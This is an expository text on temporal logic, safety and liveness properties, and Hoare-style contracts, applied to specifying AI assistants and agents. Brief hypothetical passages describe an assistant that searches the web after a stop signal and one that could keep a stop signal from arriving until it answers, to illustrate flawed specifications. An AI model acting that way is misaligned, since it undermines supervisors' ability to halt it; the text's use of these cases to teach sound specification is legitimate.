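Farzan (2020) points out in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* that no linear-time property can distinguish two systems with the same traces. For example, one vending machine might let the customer choose soda or beer after paying, while another picks the drink at random as soon as it receives the money. Both machines have the same possible sequences of payments and drinks, so only a branching-time formula can require that both drinks still be available after payment.

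A log therefore can't establish AG EF halted, which requires a model of the system or some other way to find out what it could have done. The property can also be weaker than it sounds. A bare language model can produce almost any text, including a command to halt, so EF halted may be true even when a halt is extremely unlikely. EF halted also doesn't mean that the supervisor can bring about the halt. Expressing that requires a further extension called alternating-time logic.

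### The dispute over linear and branching time

When Pnueli's logic was new, computer scientists disagreed about whether it should treat time as linear or branching. Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, showed that the same formulas have different meanings under the two views. In linear time there is one real future, so if p is not never true, it must be true sometime. In branching time, "not never" means that p is true at some point in at least one possible future, and "sometime" means that p is true at some point in all of them.

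Lamport proved that neither linear nor branching temporal logic can express everything the other can. Linear logic can't express that p is possible, and branching logic can't express FG p, which means that p eventually becomes true and stays true. He thought branching logic suited algorithms that explore all their choices and succeed if any one of them works, since the question there is whether a good future exists. For programs with several processes running at once, he thought linear logic was the better fit, because the choices represent different orders of events and the program must work in whichever order occurs.

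He had two main arguments for using linear time for such concurrent programs. The first was that his branching logic couldn't express the common fair-scheduling assumption that a process which is ready infinitely often will eventually run. The second was that people often prove that p eventually happens by supposing that it never does and deriving a contradiction. This method relies on F p ∨ G ¬p, which always holds in linear time but can fail in branching time, because p may happen in some futures and not in others.

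Lamport also rejected combining the two logics, arguing that a good logic should hide irrelevant details. He even left out the "next" operator as too expressive. Ben-Ari, Manna and Pnueli later combined the two logics in *The Temporal Logic of Branching Time* (1981). They considered the choice between them a practical one that depended on the programs and properties being studied and had little to do with the nature of time. Their system, UB, introduced explicit quantifiers for "all paths" and "some path", and they reported that it was no more complex than the two separate systems.

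Ben-Ari and colleagues overstated the power of UB when they wrote that it could express everything that either kind of earlier system could. CTL is UB with "until" added, and Katoen shows that even CTL can't express FG p. The nearest candidate is AF AG p. Suppose an assistant starts out idle and may stay idle forever, but may also wake at any time, do one last job and then idle forever. Every run ends in permanent idleness, so FG idle is true. But on the run where the assistant never wakes, it could still wake at any step, so AG idle never becomes true and AF AG idle is false. A later logic, CTL*, lets path quantifiers and temporal operators combine freely and includes both LTL and CTL.

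The argument then moved to the running time of model checking, which automatically checks all of a finite system's traces, or its whole tree, against a formula. For a system of size m and a formula of length n, model checking takes time proportional to m·n for CTL, while the standard method for LTL takes time proportional to m times an exponential in n. Supporters of LTL replied that formulas are usually short. In *Linear vs. Branching Time*, Vardi (1998) summarizes the prevailing belief that LTL makes specifying easier and CTL makes verification easier.

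Industry mostly chose linear time. Intel's engineers had found CTL not expressive enough, ForSpec was linear, and PSL is built on LTL with a branching-time extension. Clarke, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, wrote in a 2009 email that Vardi quotes, "I no longer want to be considered a proponent of Branching Time Logic."

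## Safety properties and liveness properties

Pnueli's invariances and eventualities are the simplest cases of safety and liveness properties, a division that covers every property of single traces, whatever language it is stated in. Lamport introduced the division in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), published the same year as Pnueli's paper. He said that a safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. His examples were the two halves of total correctness. Partial correctness is a safety property because it forbids the program to stop with a wrong result, and termination is a liveness property.

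Lamport recalled in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) that he started writing algorithms for several cooperating processes in 1973 and soon found they were easy to get wrong. Floyd had shown how to prove partial correctness and termination, but few of Lamport's algorithms were supposed to terminate, so he generalized partial correctness to safety and termination to liveness. He borrowed the names "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, a notation for modeling concurrent systems, where they have different meanings.

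### The definitions

Lamport made his idea of safety precise in 1984. A year later Alpern and Schneider gave a slightly broader definition of safety and the first precise definition of liveness. Write αβ for a finite trace α followed by an infinite trace β, and σᵢ for the first i states of an infinite trace σ. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", P is a safety property if

∀σ: σ ∉ P → (∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P),

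and a liveness property if

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P.

A trace that violates a safety property does so by some definite step, and no continuation from that step can satisfy the property. Any finite trace, however, can be continued so that it satisfies a given liveness property.

The ban on searches after the stop signal is a safety property. The assistant breaks it at step 8 of its trace, and no later step can undo the violation. The formula G(request → F answer) is a liveness property, because any finite log could continue with an answer, however many requests are open. Alpern and Schneider also count first-come-first-served service as a safety property, since the bad thing is serving a later request before an earlier one.

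The continuation β can be any sequence of states, even one the program could never produce. An assistant that has crashed permanently will never answer, but a trace in which it crashes and later answers is still a sequence of states, so F answer is a liveness property. Whether a requirement is a safety or liveness property doesn't depend on the program.

The good thing that a liveness property requires need not happen at an identifiable point, unlike the bad thing that a safety property forbids, which must. For example, GF progress requires progress to occur infinitely often, so no single occurrence satisfies it.

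Alpern and Schneider considered two stricter definitions of liveness. One would require a single continuation β that works after every finite trace. This excludes a requirement such as "if the user opts in at the first step, the assistant eventually stays in verbose mode forever, and otherwise it eventually leaves that mode forever", because the right continuation depends on how the trace began. The other would require that any trace satisfying the property still satisfy it after any finite trace is added to the front. This excludes even G(request → F answer). A trace with no requests or answers satisfies that formula, but adding a request to the front violates it. Alpern and Schneider thought requirements of both kinds were clearly liveness properties, so they kept the broader definition.

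### Every property splits in two

Many requirements belong to neither class, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A trace therefore satisfies a requirement exactly when it satisfies both parts.

The idea of the proof is simple. Take any property P, and call a finite trace fatal if none of its continuations satisfies P. Now define two sets of infinite traces:

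- Safe(P) contains every trace that has no fatal beginning.
- Live(P) contains every trace that satisfies P and every trace that has a fatal beginning.

Safe(P) is a safety property because every trace outside it has a finite prefix that cannot be extended to a trace in P. Any other trace with that prefix is also outside Safe(P).

Live(P) is a liveness property. If a finite trace is fatal, all its continuations have a fatal beginning and so belong to Live(P). If it isn't fatal, at least one continuation satisfies P and so belongs to Live(P).

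A trace in both sets has no fatal beginning, so it can belong to Live(P) only by satisfying P. Conversely, a trace that satisfies P can't have a fatal beginning, because the trace itself continues each of its beginnings and satisfies P. It therefore belongs to both sets, and their intersection is exactly P.

Alpern and Schneider used topology in the proof, following a characterization by Gordon Plotkin. Each basic open set is the set of all traces that share a given beginning, and an open set is any union of basic open sets. A set is closed if its complement is open, and dense if it meets every nonempty open set.

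Safety properties are exactly the closed sets. P is a safety property when every trace outside P has a finite beginning whose continuations all lie outside P, which means that the complement of P is a union of basic open sets. Liveness properties are exactly the dense sets. P is a liveness property when every finite trace has a continuation in P, which means that P meets every basic open set.

Let C be the closure of P, which is the smallest closed set that contains P. Let L be ¬C ∪ P, where ¬C is the complement of C. Then

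L ∩ C = (¬C ∪ P) ∩ C = (¬C ∩ C) ∪ (P ∩ C) = P.

C is closed, so it is a safety property. To see that L is dense, suppose that some nonempty open set O doesn't meet it. Then O lies inside C but outside P. Removing O from C leaves a closed set that contains P and is smaller than C, which contradicts the choice of C. So L is dense and therefore a liveness property. C and L are equal to Safe(P) and Live(P).

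Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, turned the theorem into a procedure for requirements written as Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states and moves among them as it reads an infinite trace one state at a time. It accepts the trace if it visits certain marked states infinitely often. It can reject a trace by running out of permitted moves, which corresponds to a bad thing happening, or by never again visiting a marked state, which corresponds to a good thing failing to happen. Software can translate LTL formulas into Büchi automata.

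To find the safety part of a requirement, one deletes every state from which its automaton cannot accept any trace, then marks all the remaining states as accepting. The automaton can now reject a trace only by running out of moves. The original requirement was a safety property if the automaton still accepts the same traces as before, and a liveness property if it now accepts every trace.

### Two limits on the theorem

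The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the trivial one that every trace satisfies. If P is a safety property, any trace that violates it has a finite prefix that cannot be extended to a trace satisfying P. If P is also a liveness property, every finite trace can be extended to one satisfying P, so no such prefix exists and no trace violates P.

Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, but it is also the intersection of two liveness properties if there are at least two possible states. To prove this, Alpern and Schneider pick two states, a and b. They let A be the set of traces that end by repeating a forever, and B the set of those that end by repeating b forever. Both are liveness properties because any finite trace can continue with an endless run of either state. Adding traces to a liveness property leaves it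 a liveness property, so for any property P, P ∪ A and P ∪ B are also liveness properties. Their intersection is P because A and B have no trace in common.

The same trick works on a plain ban. G ¬leak, which forbids leaks, is equivalent to requiring both of these formulas:

G ¬leak ∨ FG halted

G ¬leak ∨ FG ¬halted

A trace with a leak can satisfy the first formula if the assistant eventually halts for good, and the second if it eventually runs for good, but it can't satisfy both. No finite log is enough to show that either formula alone is violated, but a log with one leak is enough to show that they can't both hold. A list of requirements may therefore amount to a ban even if every item on it is a liveness property. The intersection of safety properties is always a safety property, but the intersection of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property. Plotkin was unhappy with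 Alpern and Schneider's definition for this reason.

### Two requirements taken apart

For total correctness, a finite trace is fatal if the program started with the precondition true and has finished with the postcondition false. The safety part contains the traces on which this never happens:

pre → G(done → post).

This is partial correctness. The liveness part contains the traces that satisfy total correctness and those with a fatal beginning. On all of them, either the precondition was false at the start or the program finishes, rightly or wrongly:

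pre → F done.

This is termination, which says nothing about whether the result is right.

The same method applies to a requirement on the firm's assistant. Suppose that after the supervisor presses a stop button, the assistant may save its work and close its files but do nothing else, and must then switch off. Let "cleanup" be true at any step where the assistant takes no action other than cleaning up, including the step of the press itself. The requirement is

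G(press → (cleanup U off)).

Since φ U ψ is equivalent to (φ W ψ) ∧ F ψ, the formula splits into

G(press → (cleanup W off)) and G(press → F off).

The formula with W is a safety property, because the assistant violates it at a specific step, the first one after a press where it does something other than clean up while still on. The formula with F is a liveness property, because any finite trace can continue with the assistant switching off. If the stop signal in the assistant's trace counts as a press, the web search at step 8 violates the safety part, and the halt at step 9 satisfies the liveness part. An assistant that cleaned up forever would satisfy the safety part but violate the liveness part.

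G(press → F off) is stricter than the liveness part constructed in the theorem, which holds on every trace that violates the safety part. Combining either one with the W formula gives the original requirement, so the liveness part isn't unique.

Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck classified p U q ("p until q") as a liveness property in 1985. Alpern and Schneider objected that it also has an element of safety, because if p becomes false before q becomes true, nothing that happens later can satisfy the formula.

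### Adding a deadline

Write F≤k φ for "φ holds now or within the next k steps". LTL can express this as φ ∨ X φ ∨ XX φ and so on, up to k copies of X. The bounded response property

G(request → F≤k answer)

is a safety property, although the same formula without a deadline is a liveness property. Once k steps have passed after a request without an answer, no later answer can repair the violation. With k = 3, the assistant's trace violates the formula at position 7, because the request at position 4 has received no answer at positions 4 to 7.

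A deadline makes the requirement stricter, since late answers now count as failures. The firm also has to choose a value of k large enough that it doesn't reject an assistant that does careful work, but small enough that the deadline is useful to someone waiting for an answer.

Deadlines in seconds need more care than deadlines in steps. Suppose each state includes a clock reading, a request arrives at time 0, and an answer is due within 10 seconds. The next readings are 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, each halving the remaining time. If no answer ever comes, this trace violates the requirement, but at every step there is still time to answer. By the strict definition, then, the requirement isn't a safety property.

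Real clocks don't behave like this. On traces where time increases without bound, a missed deadline always shows up after finitely many steps. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) therefore defined safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time, to explain why bounded response resembles safety.

### Proving each part

Lamport separated safety from liveness because the proofs use different techniques. Proving a safety property requires an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. In Lamport's example, a producer puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and a consumer takes them out. The proof must show that the number of messages n always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Since the two processes may take their steps in any order, the proof must also show that neither can falsify a condition the other relies on. For instance,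 once the consumer has found a message in the buffer, it relies on the buffer not being empty, and the producer can't falsify this because it can only add messages.

A proof of liveness needs a quantity that decreases but can't do so forever, like the remainder r in Hoare's division program. Suppose that after a press the assistant closes its open files one at a time and then switches off. The number of open files falls at each step and can't go below zero, so the assistant eventually switches off. The argument also needs a safety property, the invariant that the assistant opens no new files while closing the others. In *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, Owicki and Lamport used safety properties this way in their method for proving liveness with temporal logic.

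In 1987, Alpern and Schneider showed why invariance arguments and decreasing quantities had become the standard techniques for proving safety and liveness. They considered properties that can be specified by a deterministic Büchi automaton, which never has a choice of moves. For such a property, an invariance argument is always enough to prove safety, but proving liveness also requires a decreasing quantity.

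In an AI assistant's loop, no quantity is guaranteed to decrease, because the language model may make another tool call at every turn. The controlling program can create a decreasing quantity by capping the number of calls. If it allows 50 calls per request, the number remaining falls with each call, so the loop must end as long as every call returns. This proof holds whatever the model writes, but it shows only that the assistant stops working on the request, not that it produces an answer.

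### Liveness requirements that forbid steps

People often write a specification as a safety property S, which determines the steps a system may take, and a liveness property L, which requires some steps to happen eventually. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives an example in which L also restricts the steps. Under S, a number x starts at 1 and can change only by being multiplied by a whole number from 2 to 7. L requires x to be odd infinitely often. L is a liveness property because any finite sequence of values could continue with odd ones. But under S, once x is even, it stays even. S and L together therefore forbid multiplying by 2, 4 or 6, although S alone allows all three.

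The pair S, L is machine closed if every finite trace that satisfies S can be extended to a trace that satisfies both S and L. Lamport advises writing machine-closed system specifications, because otherwise a reader can't tell from the rule for steps whether a step is allowed.

The firm could easily make this mistake. Suppose that S forbids any answer after the stop signal, and L is G(request → F answer). At step 7 of the assistant's trace, the signal arrives while a request is still open, so no continuation can satisfy both. Together, the two formulas forbid the supervisor to send the signal while a request is open. An assistant that kept the signal from arriving until it had answered would satisfy them, which is the opposite of what the firm wants. The firm can remove the conflict by changing L to

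G(request → F(answer ∨ O stop)),

so that the duty to answer lapses once the signal has come.

The split in Alpern and Schneider's theorem is always machine closed, because any finite trace that isn't fatal can be continued in a way that satisfies P. In Lamport's example, their construction would move the hidden ban into the safety part, which would then allow multiplication only by 3, 5 or 7. Finding such bans in an existing specification is harder. One respondent to the forum question *Is there a decision procedure for telling whether a spec is machine-closed?* (2024) explained that software could in principle check any finite-state system for machine closure, but knew of no tool that does.

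### Lists of requirements for AI agents

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, wrote 30 temporal-logic requirements for systems in which a host agent divides a user's request into sub-tasks and delegates them to other agents and tools. They sorted the requirements into six categories. Alpern and Schneider's definitions reduce these to two, with two requirements left over:

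| Category in the list | Number | Example | Usual form | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 12 | Every request eventually gets a response. | AG(p → AF q) | Liveness |
| Safety | 10 | A sub-task becomes completed only if it was in progress just before. | AG(p → q) | Safety |
| Completeness | 1 | Every request eventually leads to a plan or a clarification. | AG(p → AF q) | Liveness |
| Fairness | 2 | Every call to another agent eventually gets a response. | AG(p → AF q) | Liveness |
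| Transition constraints | 3 | After a failure with no fallback, the next state is retry, error or canceled. | AG(p → AX q) | Safety |
| Reachability | 2 | The host agent can reach a state where it replies. | EF p | Neither |

The reachability requirements fall outside the classification because they concern possible futures. They are also weaker than their descriptions suggest. Allegrini and colleagues describe one requirement, of the form EF p, as meaning that it is "always possible" to reach a reply, but it requires only that a reply be reachable from the starting state. AG EF p would require a reply to be reachable from every state the system can enter.

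Some of the requirements conflict in the way that machine closure is meant to prevent. Every sub-task that the system is dispatching must eventually be in progress, but a canceled sub-task must stay canceled. If a user cancels a sub-task during dispatch, no continuation can satisfy both requirements. The list also requires the system to eventually start every sub-task in a plan, but forbids it to start one before the sub-tasks it depends on are complete. Because the list makes the error state permanent, if one sub-task ends in error, the system can never start those that depend on it, and the whole specification fails. These conflicts would be resolved if the duties to start and dispatch sub-tasks lapsed after a cancellation or an error.

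"Safety" often has a wider meaning in work on AI. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety property of an agent's plan as any formula of LTL, CTL or a probabilistic version of CTL, so a liveness property such as "the agent eventually answers" would qualify. Conversely, "the assistant never uses a semicolon" is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, although using one would not endanger anyone.

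Many AI safety requirements aren't safety properties in the technical sense. "The assistant eventually halts after the stop signal" is a liveness property. "The supervisor can always halt it" and a limit on the probability of harm aren't properties of single traces. Some confidentiality requirements are hyperproperties, which compare several traces.

A specification without liveness properties can be too easy to satisfy. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) presents a design in which a supervising agent ensures that every state change respects global invariants, and defers liveness to a later paper. A supervising agent that rejected every change would preserve the invariants, provided they held at the start.

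*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of requirement. Its system checks an agent's plan, written as a short program, before the agent runs any tools. One policy, for agents that help a computer security team, requires the agent to resolve or escalate each incident ticket before it finishes. The paper calls this a liveness property and writes it as "whenever a ticket is open, it is eventually closed". Taken literally, though, the English policy is a safety property, because the agent violates it only by finishing with a ticket still open. An agent that never finishes therefore complies. The formula is stricter because it also rejects an agent that works forever while a ticket stays open.

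Another of their rules applies when a model that reads untrusted text has supplied the identity of a computer. The agent must then confirm the computer's identity before cutting it off from the network:

AG(untrusted → A[¬isolate U confirm]).

Nikolaou and colleagues present this formula as a rule about order, but because it uses U instead of W, it also rules out a harmless plan in which the agent neither confirms the computer's identity nor isolates the computer.

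## How far each language can express the other

A triple describes only the two ends of a run, while temporal logic describes the whole run, and LTL can express triples. But if preconditions may refer to a record of past events, they can express many temporal requirements, including some that LTL can't, though even then they can't express liveness properties.

### Triples as temporal formulas

The earlier formula for partial correctness, pre → G(done → post), already translates a triple {P} S {Q} for a single run. With "start" marking the program's first instruction and "end" its exit, it becomes

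(start ∧ P) → G(end → Q).

For total correctness, the right-hand side becomes F(end ∧ Q).

To let the postcondition refer to the original input, Manna and Pnueli use variables whose values stay fixed throughout a trace, like x₀ in the triples for addition. One of their programs computes a factorial. It counts y₁ down to 0 and builds up the result in y₂, and its partial correctness is

(start ∧ y₁ = x ∧ x ≥ 0) → G(end → y₂ = x!).

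Here x is the original value of y₁. LTL has no variables that range over numbers, so strictly speaking this is a separate LTL formula for each value of x.

An assistant answers many questions in one run. Let "call" and "return" mark the beginning and end of each piece of work, and let the fixed variable a stand for the input. Putting G in front of the earlier formula gives

G((call ∧ P ∧ in = a) → G(return → Q(a, out))).

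This is too strict. Suppose a user asks for the March total, which is 450 dollars, and then for the April total, which is 610. The assistant's second answer, 610, violates the formula, because the inner G requires every later answer to be the March total. The condition should apply only to the first return after the call:

G((call ∧ P ∧ in = a) → (¬return W (return ∧ Q(a, out)))).

With W, either the call never returns or its result is right, which is partial correctness. Replacing W with U also requires the call to return, which gives total correctness. Both versions assume that each call ends before the next begins. Overlapping calls need identifiers that match each result to its input.

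Alpern and Schneider represent total correctness as a Büchi automaton that stays in a non-accepting state while the program runs. Making that state accepting too gives partial correctness, as does replacing U (until) with W (weak until) in the temporal logic formula.

Owicki and Lamport point out that every formula in their temporal logic concerns one whole program, so the logic can't express a Hoare triple about part of that program. Hoare's rules depend on such triples.

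### Storing the past in a variable

In the other direction, suppose the firm wants the assistant to send nothing outside once it has read a secret file:

G(read_secret → G ¬send_out).

If the send tool's contract mentions only the message and the recipient, it can't express this rule, because the same message to the same recipient is acceptable before the reading and forbidden afterwards. The firm can solve this with a history variable, an added variable that records past events so that a condition on one state can refer to them. Here it is a flag called secret_read, which is false at the start:

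| Action | Precondition | Effect on secret_read |
|---|---|---|
| Read a secret file | none | becomes true |
| Send a message outside | secret_read is false | none |
| Anything else | none | none |

If the suppliers' file counts as secret, the assistant sets the flag at step 5 of its trace, so the precondition for sending is false at step 6. The rule therefore blocks "Please deliver on Tuesday", although that message reveals no prices. It allows the web search at step 8, because the flag doesn't prevent leaks through other channels.

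Testing the flag and sending the message must form a single step. Otherwise one sub-agent could find the flag false, another could read a secret file and share its contents, and the first could then send them. The assistant must also be unable to reset the flag.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider, who had helped define safety and liveness, used nearly the same rule for downloaded programs. He drew it as an automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read". He then rewrote the automaton as a two-valued variable and a list of Dijkstra's guarded commands, which are instructions that run only when a condition holds.

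The same conversion works for every safety property that a finite automaton recognizes. First delete any automaton state from which no acceptable continuation exists. Then store the automaton's current state in a variable q, and write δ(q, a) for the state it moves to from q on action a. Each action a gets

- the precondition that δ(q, a) exists, and
- the effect q := δ(q, a).

The preconditions permit exactly the runs that satisfy the property. If every action in a run meets its precondition, the automaton always has a next move, so the run satisfies the property. If an action fails its precondition, no continuation of the run can satisfy the property. When the automaton has a choice of moves, q can hold the set of states it might be in, and an action fails its precondition if it would leave that set empty.

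Preconditions that use an added variable can express some requirements that linear temporal logic (LTL) can't. Wolper proved that LTL can't express "p holds at every even position". A contract can express it with a variable that switches between "even" and "odd" at each step and a precondition that p be true whenever the variable is "even". LTL can also express it if the system's state includes that variable.

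A step can have a precondition even if nothing can prevent the step. A bounded response property, which requires a response within a set time, is a safety property, but blocking actions may not be enough to enforce it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that an enforcement program can block from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Such a program can enforce "no login within three time units of a failure" by blocking logins, but it can't enforce "a delivery follows each request within three time units", because the violation happens when the clock ticks and the program can't block the tick. Enforcing that deadline requires a component that can make the delivery itself.

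### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) combines history variables with Dijkstra's weakest preconditions in a design for AI agents. The parties to a task agree on a condition C that must hold at all times. C refers to a recorded state, which can include as much history as the contract needs. Each tool comes with a model of the states that a call might lead to, and the agent must supply a formal proof that C holds in all of them. A program called the Airlock, which sits between the agent and its tools, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

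In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights within a budget of 2,000 euros. A rule capping each night at 600 euros would protect the budget, but it would reject nights at 900, 500 and 500 euros, which cost 1,900 in total. The contract instead records the total committed so far and requires it to stay within 2,000. The agent can then divide the money as it likes, as long as it proves that each booking keeps the total within the limit.

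The condition the agent has to prove differs from Dijkstra's weakest precondition in several ways. C must hold during the call as well as at the end, so a tool can't violate C and restore it before returning. The agent may see only part of the state, so its proof must cover every state consistent with what it sees, including changes that may occur before the call starts. And the proof doesn't show that the call will return.

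The agent must also prove that the model allows the call at least one outcome. Otherwise, a call with no possible outcomes would pass automatically, since C would hold in all of them. Ciliberto and colleagues use this requirement to attach preconditions to tools. They remove every outcome from a tool's model when its precondition is false, so the agent cannot prove that one exists. The firm could use this method to restrict its send tool to states where secret_read is false.

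Ciliberto and colleagues prove that C holds from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The argument is an induction over steps, like the proof of a loop invariant. It assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the models cover everything the tools and the outside world can do, and that the Airlock works as specified and preserves C when it acts by itself. If a model omits a booking fee, a correct proof could still authorize a payment that exceeds the budget. It is not yet known whether agents can find the proofs with an acceptable amount of resources.

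An agent that never submits a valid proof can't break the contract, even though it never books a hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore describe their guarantees as safety properties, which don't ensure that a pending request will run or that the agency will be paid. They can guarantee that closing the contract will begin by a deadline, because the Airlock can end the contract and refund the family without the agent's help, and it starts doing so while enough time remains.

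### Requirements that something happen

Preconditions cannot express a liveness property that some trace violates, no matter how much of the history they draw on. For example, suppose some preconditions permitted exactly the traces that satisfy G(request → F answer). Every finite trace has a continuation that satisfies this formula, so the preconditions would have to permit every step of every finite trace. But then they would also permit an infinite trace in which the assistant receives a request and reads files forever without answering, because each step of that trace is also a step of some finite trace.

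A history variable can simplify the requirement but doesn't remove the difficulty. If the variable "pending" becomes true at a request and false at an answer, the requirement becomes GF ¬pending, meaning that pending is false infinitely often. The firm could forbid every action except answering while pending is true, but then the assistant couldn't look anything up before answering.

Conditions on single steps can still help to prove that an answer will come. Pnueli gives a rule for showing that ψ eventually follows φ, based on Floyd's method for proving that programs halt. It uses a condition A(n) that depends on a whole number n ≥ 0, and it has two premises:

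1. Whenever φ holds, A(n) holds for some n.
2. If A(n) holds before a step, then either ψ or A(n − 1) holds after it.

Since n can't go below 0, ψ must become true within n + 1 steps. The second premise is a condition on a single step, so a triple can express it:

{A(n)} step {ψ ∨ A(n − 1)}.

Manna and Pnueli apply a version of this rule to a program that raises a number to a power. It starts with the number in y₁, the exponent in y₂ and 1 in y₃. When y₂ is even, the program squares y₁ and halves y₂. When y₂ is odd, it multiplies y₃ by y₁ and subtracts 1 from y₂. It stops when y₂ reaches 0, with the result in y₃. To compute 2¹⁰, it goes through these values:

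| Steps taken | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₃ · y₁^y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 256 | 1 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 256 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The last column never changes, so the result is correct if the program stops. The value of y₂ falls at every step, so the program stops. The proof combines these facts in the condition that y₂ lies between 0 and n and the last column equals the desired power. Because n is only an upper bound, y₂ can drop from 10 to 5 in one step while n drops by 1.

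### Fairness

Pnueli's rule works only if the program keeps taking steps. When several processes share a machine, the scheduler could keep running some and never return to the one the rule depends on. Pnueli excludes such runs with a fairness condition, which requires that no process wait forever for its turn.

Fairness allows proofs of progress that depend on one process. If p stays true until process A takes a step, and A's step makes q true whenever p is true, then q eventually follows p. For example, suppose the assistant puts finished answers in an outbox and a separate process delivers whatever is there. If an answer stays in the outbox until the delivery process runs, and that process always succeeds, the answer eventually reaches the user. If the assistant can withdraw an answer, the first premise is false and the proof no longer holds.

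Some programs need a stronger form of fairness than others. Suppose two sub-agents need the same lock, and one repeatedly takes and releases it. The other can proceed whenever the lock is free, but the lock never stays free for long. Owicki and Lamport show that a weak assumption, which guarantees a turn only to a process that stays able to proceed, would let the second sub-agent wait forever. A stronger assumption rules this out by guaranteeing a turn to any process that is infinitely often able to proceed.

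Assuming fairness does not change which safety properties hold. Any finite beginning of an unfair run can also begin a fair one, so if a forbidden step never occurs in any fair run, it never occurs in an unfair run either. Fairness is itself a liveness property, so Pnueli's method proves that an answer will come by assuming another liveness property, that each process keeps getting turns.

### Where the difference lies

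What a contract can express depends first on which variables it may mention. A contract limited to a tool's own inputs and outputs can't express the rule about secret files. With suitable history variables, contracts can express any safety property, because a variable could in principle store the whole trace so far. However, a program may not always be able to check the resulting precondition.

Under partial correctness, a contract can't require anything to happen. Under total correctness, it can require only that a call return with the right result. Suppose the firm has a totally correct component for handling a single request. Every request that the controlling program passes to it gets an answer, but the component's contract can't require the controlling program to pass on every request. This requirement is a liveness property of the controlling program's loop, and LTL can express it as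 G(request → F call) if each call handles all the requests waiting at that moment.

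## The requirement to answer correctly

The firm's first requirement, that any answer the assistant returns is right, concerns one question and one answer. A Hoare triple states it directly:

{question = q ∧ files = f} answer {Correct(q, f, a)}.

Here a is the returned answer, and Correct is a condition relating it to the question and the firm's files. For the March invoices, the condition is that a equals the sum of the amounts in the file, so 450 satisfies it. The symbol f stands for the files' initial contents, just as x₀ and y₀ stand for initial values in the triple for addition. If f stood for the final contents, the assistant could make a wrong total satisfy the condition by editing the invoices.

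How the assistant arrives at the total doesn't matter. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can state the requirement too, but its temporal operators would serve only to match each answer to its question, which the Hoare triple already does by definition. Because the triple expresses partial correctness, an assistant that never answers also satisfies it.

### Answers that a program can check

Some postconditions are easy to check with a program. The output of a sort is correct if its items are in order and are the same items as in the input. Without the second condition, an empty list would always pass. The program can check both conditions without any information about how the assistant sorted the list.

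The Airlock that Ciliberto and colleagues designed only has to check an agent's proof, not find one or examine the agent's reasoning. They add that enforcing a contract can't correct mistakes in it.

Code with tests is a weaker case. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but passing doesn't show that the code is correct, because tests cover only chosen inputs and the requirement usually covers all inputs. For example, Hoare's division program would pass any number of tests with y > 0, but it runs forever when y is 0.

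### Answers that no program can check

Suppose a user asks for a fair summary of a long contract, or asks which supplier will be most reliable next year. One can still write Correct(q, f, a), but nobody knows how to define it so that a program could evaluate it when the answer arrives, because people may disagree about what makes a summary fair, and next year's deliveries haven't happened yet.

Temporal logic doesn't help define what makes an answer correct. The formula G(answer → correct) is well formed, but "correct" is an atomic proposition, and LTL takes the truth of atomic propositions as given. Hoare's rules likewise take the postcondition as given. Both languages can combine conditions, but someone has to define those conditions separately.

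In practice, a person or a second language model often grades the answer. A program can check whether the grader approved the answer, but approval differs from correctness whenever the grader makes a mistake.

### What programs check in practice

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) treats each call to a language model as the program in a Hoare triple. An ordinary program's code determines whether its postcondition holds, but nothing guarantees that a model's reply will satisfy the postcondition, so the surrounding program has to check the reply.

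The study covered 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model and act on its reply. Language-model agents did the initial analysis. One listed what each call should guarantee, using a description of the call's job but not the code. Another extracted the constraints in the code without seeing that list. Three of the researchers then reviewed the work, making 17,428 judgments in all.

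The systems contained 5,017 constraints:

| How the system imposes the constraint | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks it | 70.5% | The reply must have the expected data type. |
| The model has no means of violating it | 7.6% | The program never offers the model a certain tool. |
| Only the prompt states it | 21.9% | The model should name at most eight market indicators. |

Among constraints on the request, such as instructions and required formats, 67% appeared only in the prompt. Across all the systems, 268 of the prompt-only constraints concerned the form of the reply, such as the length of a list, and code could easily have checked them.

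The systems failed to fully meet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints on the calls, and 72% of the postconditions. Although 82% of the call sites had code checks both before and after the call, only 26 of the 492 that the researchers could judge (5.3%) met their whole contract.

Many checks tested the form of a reply rather than its meaning. STORM, a system that writes articles, prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model answers with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer.

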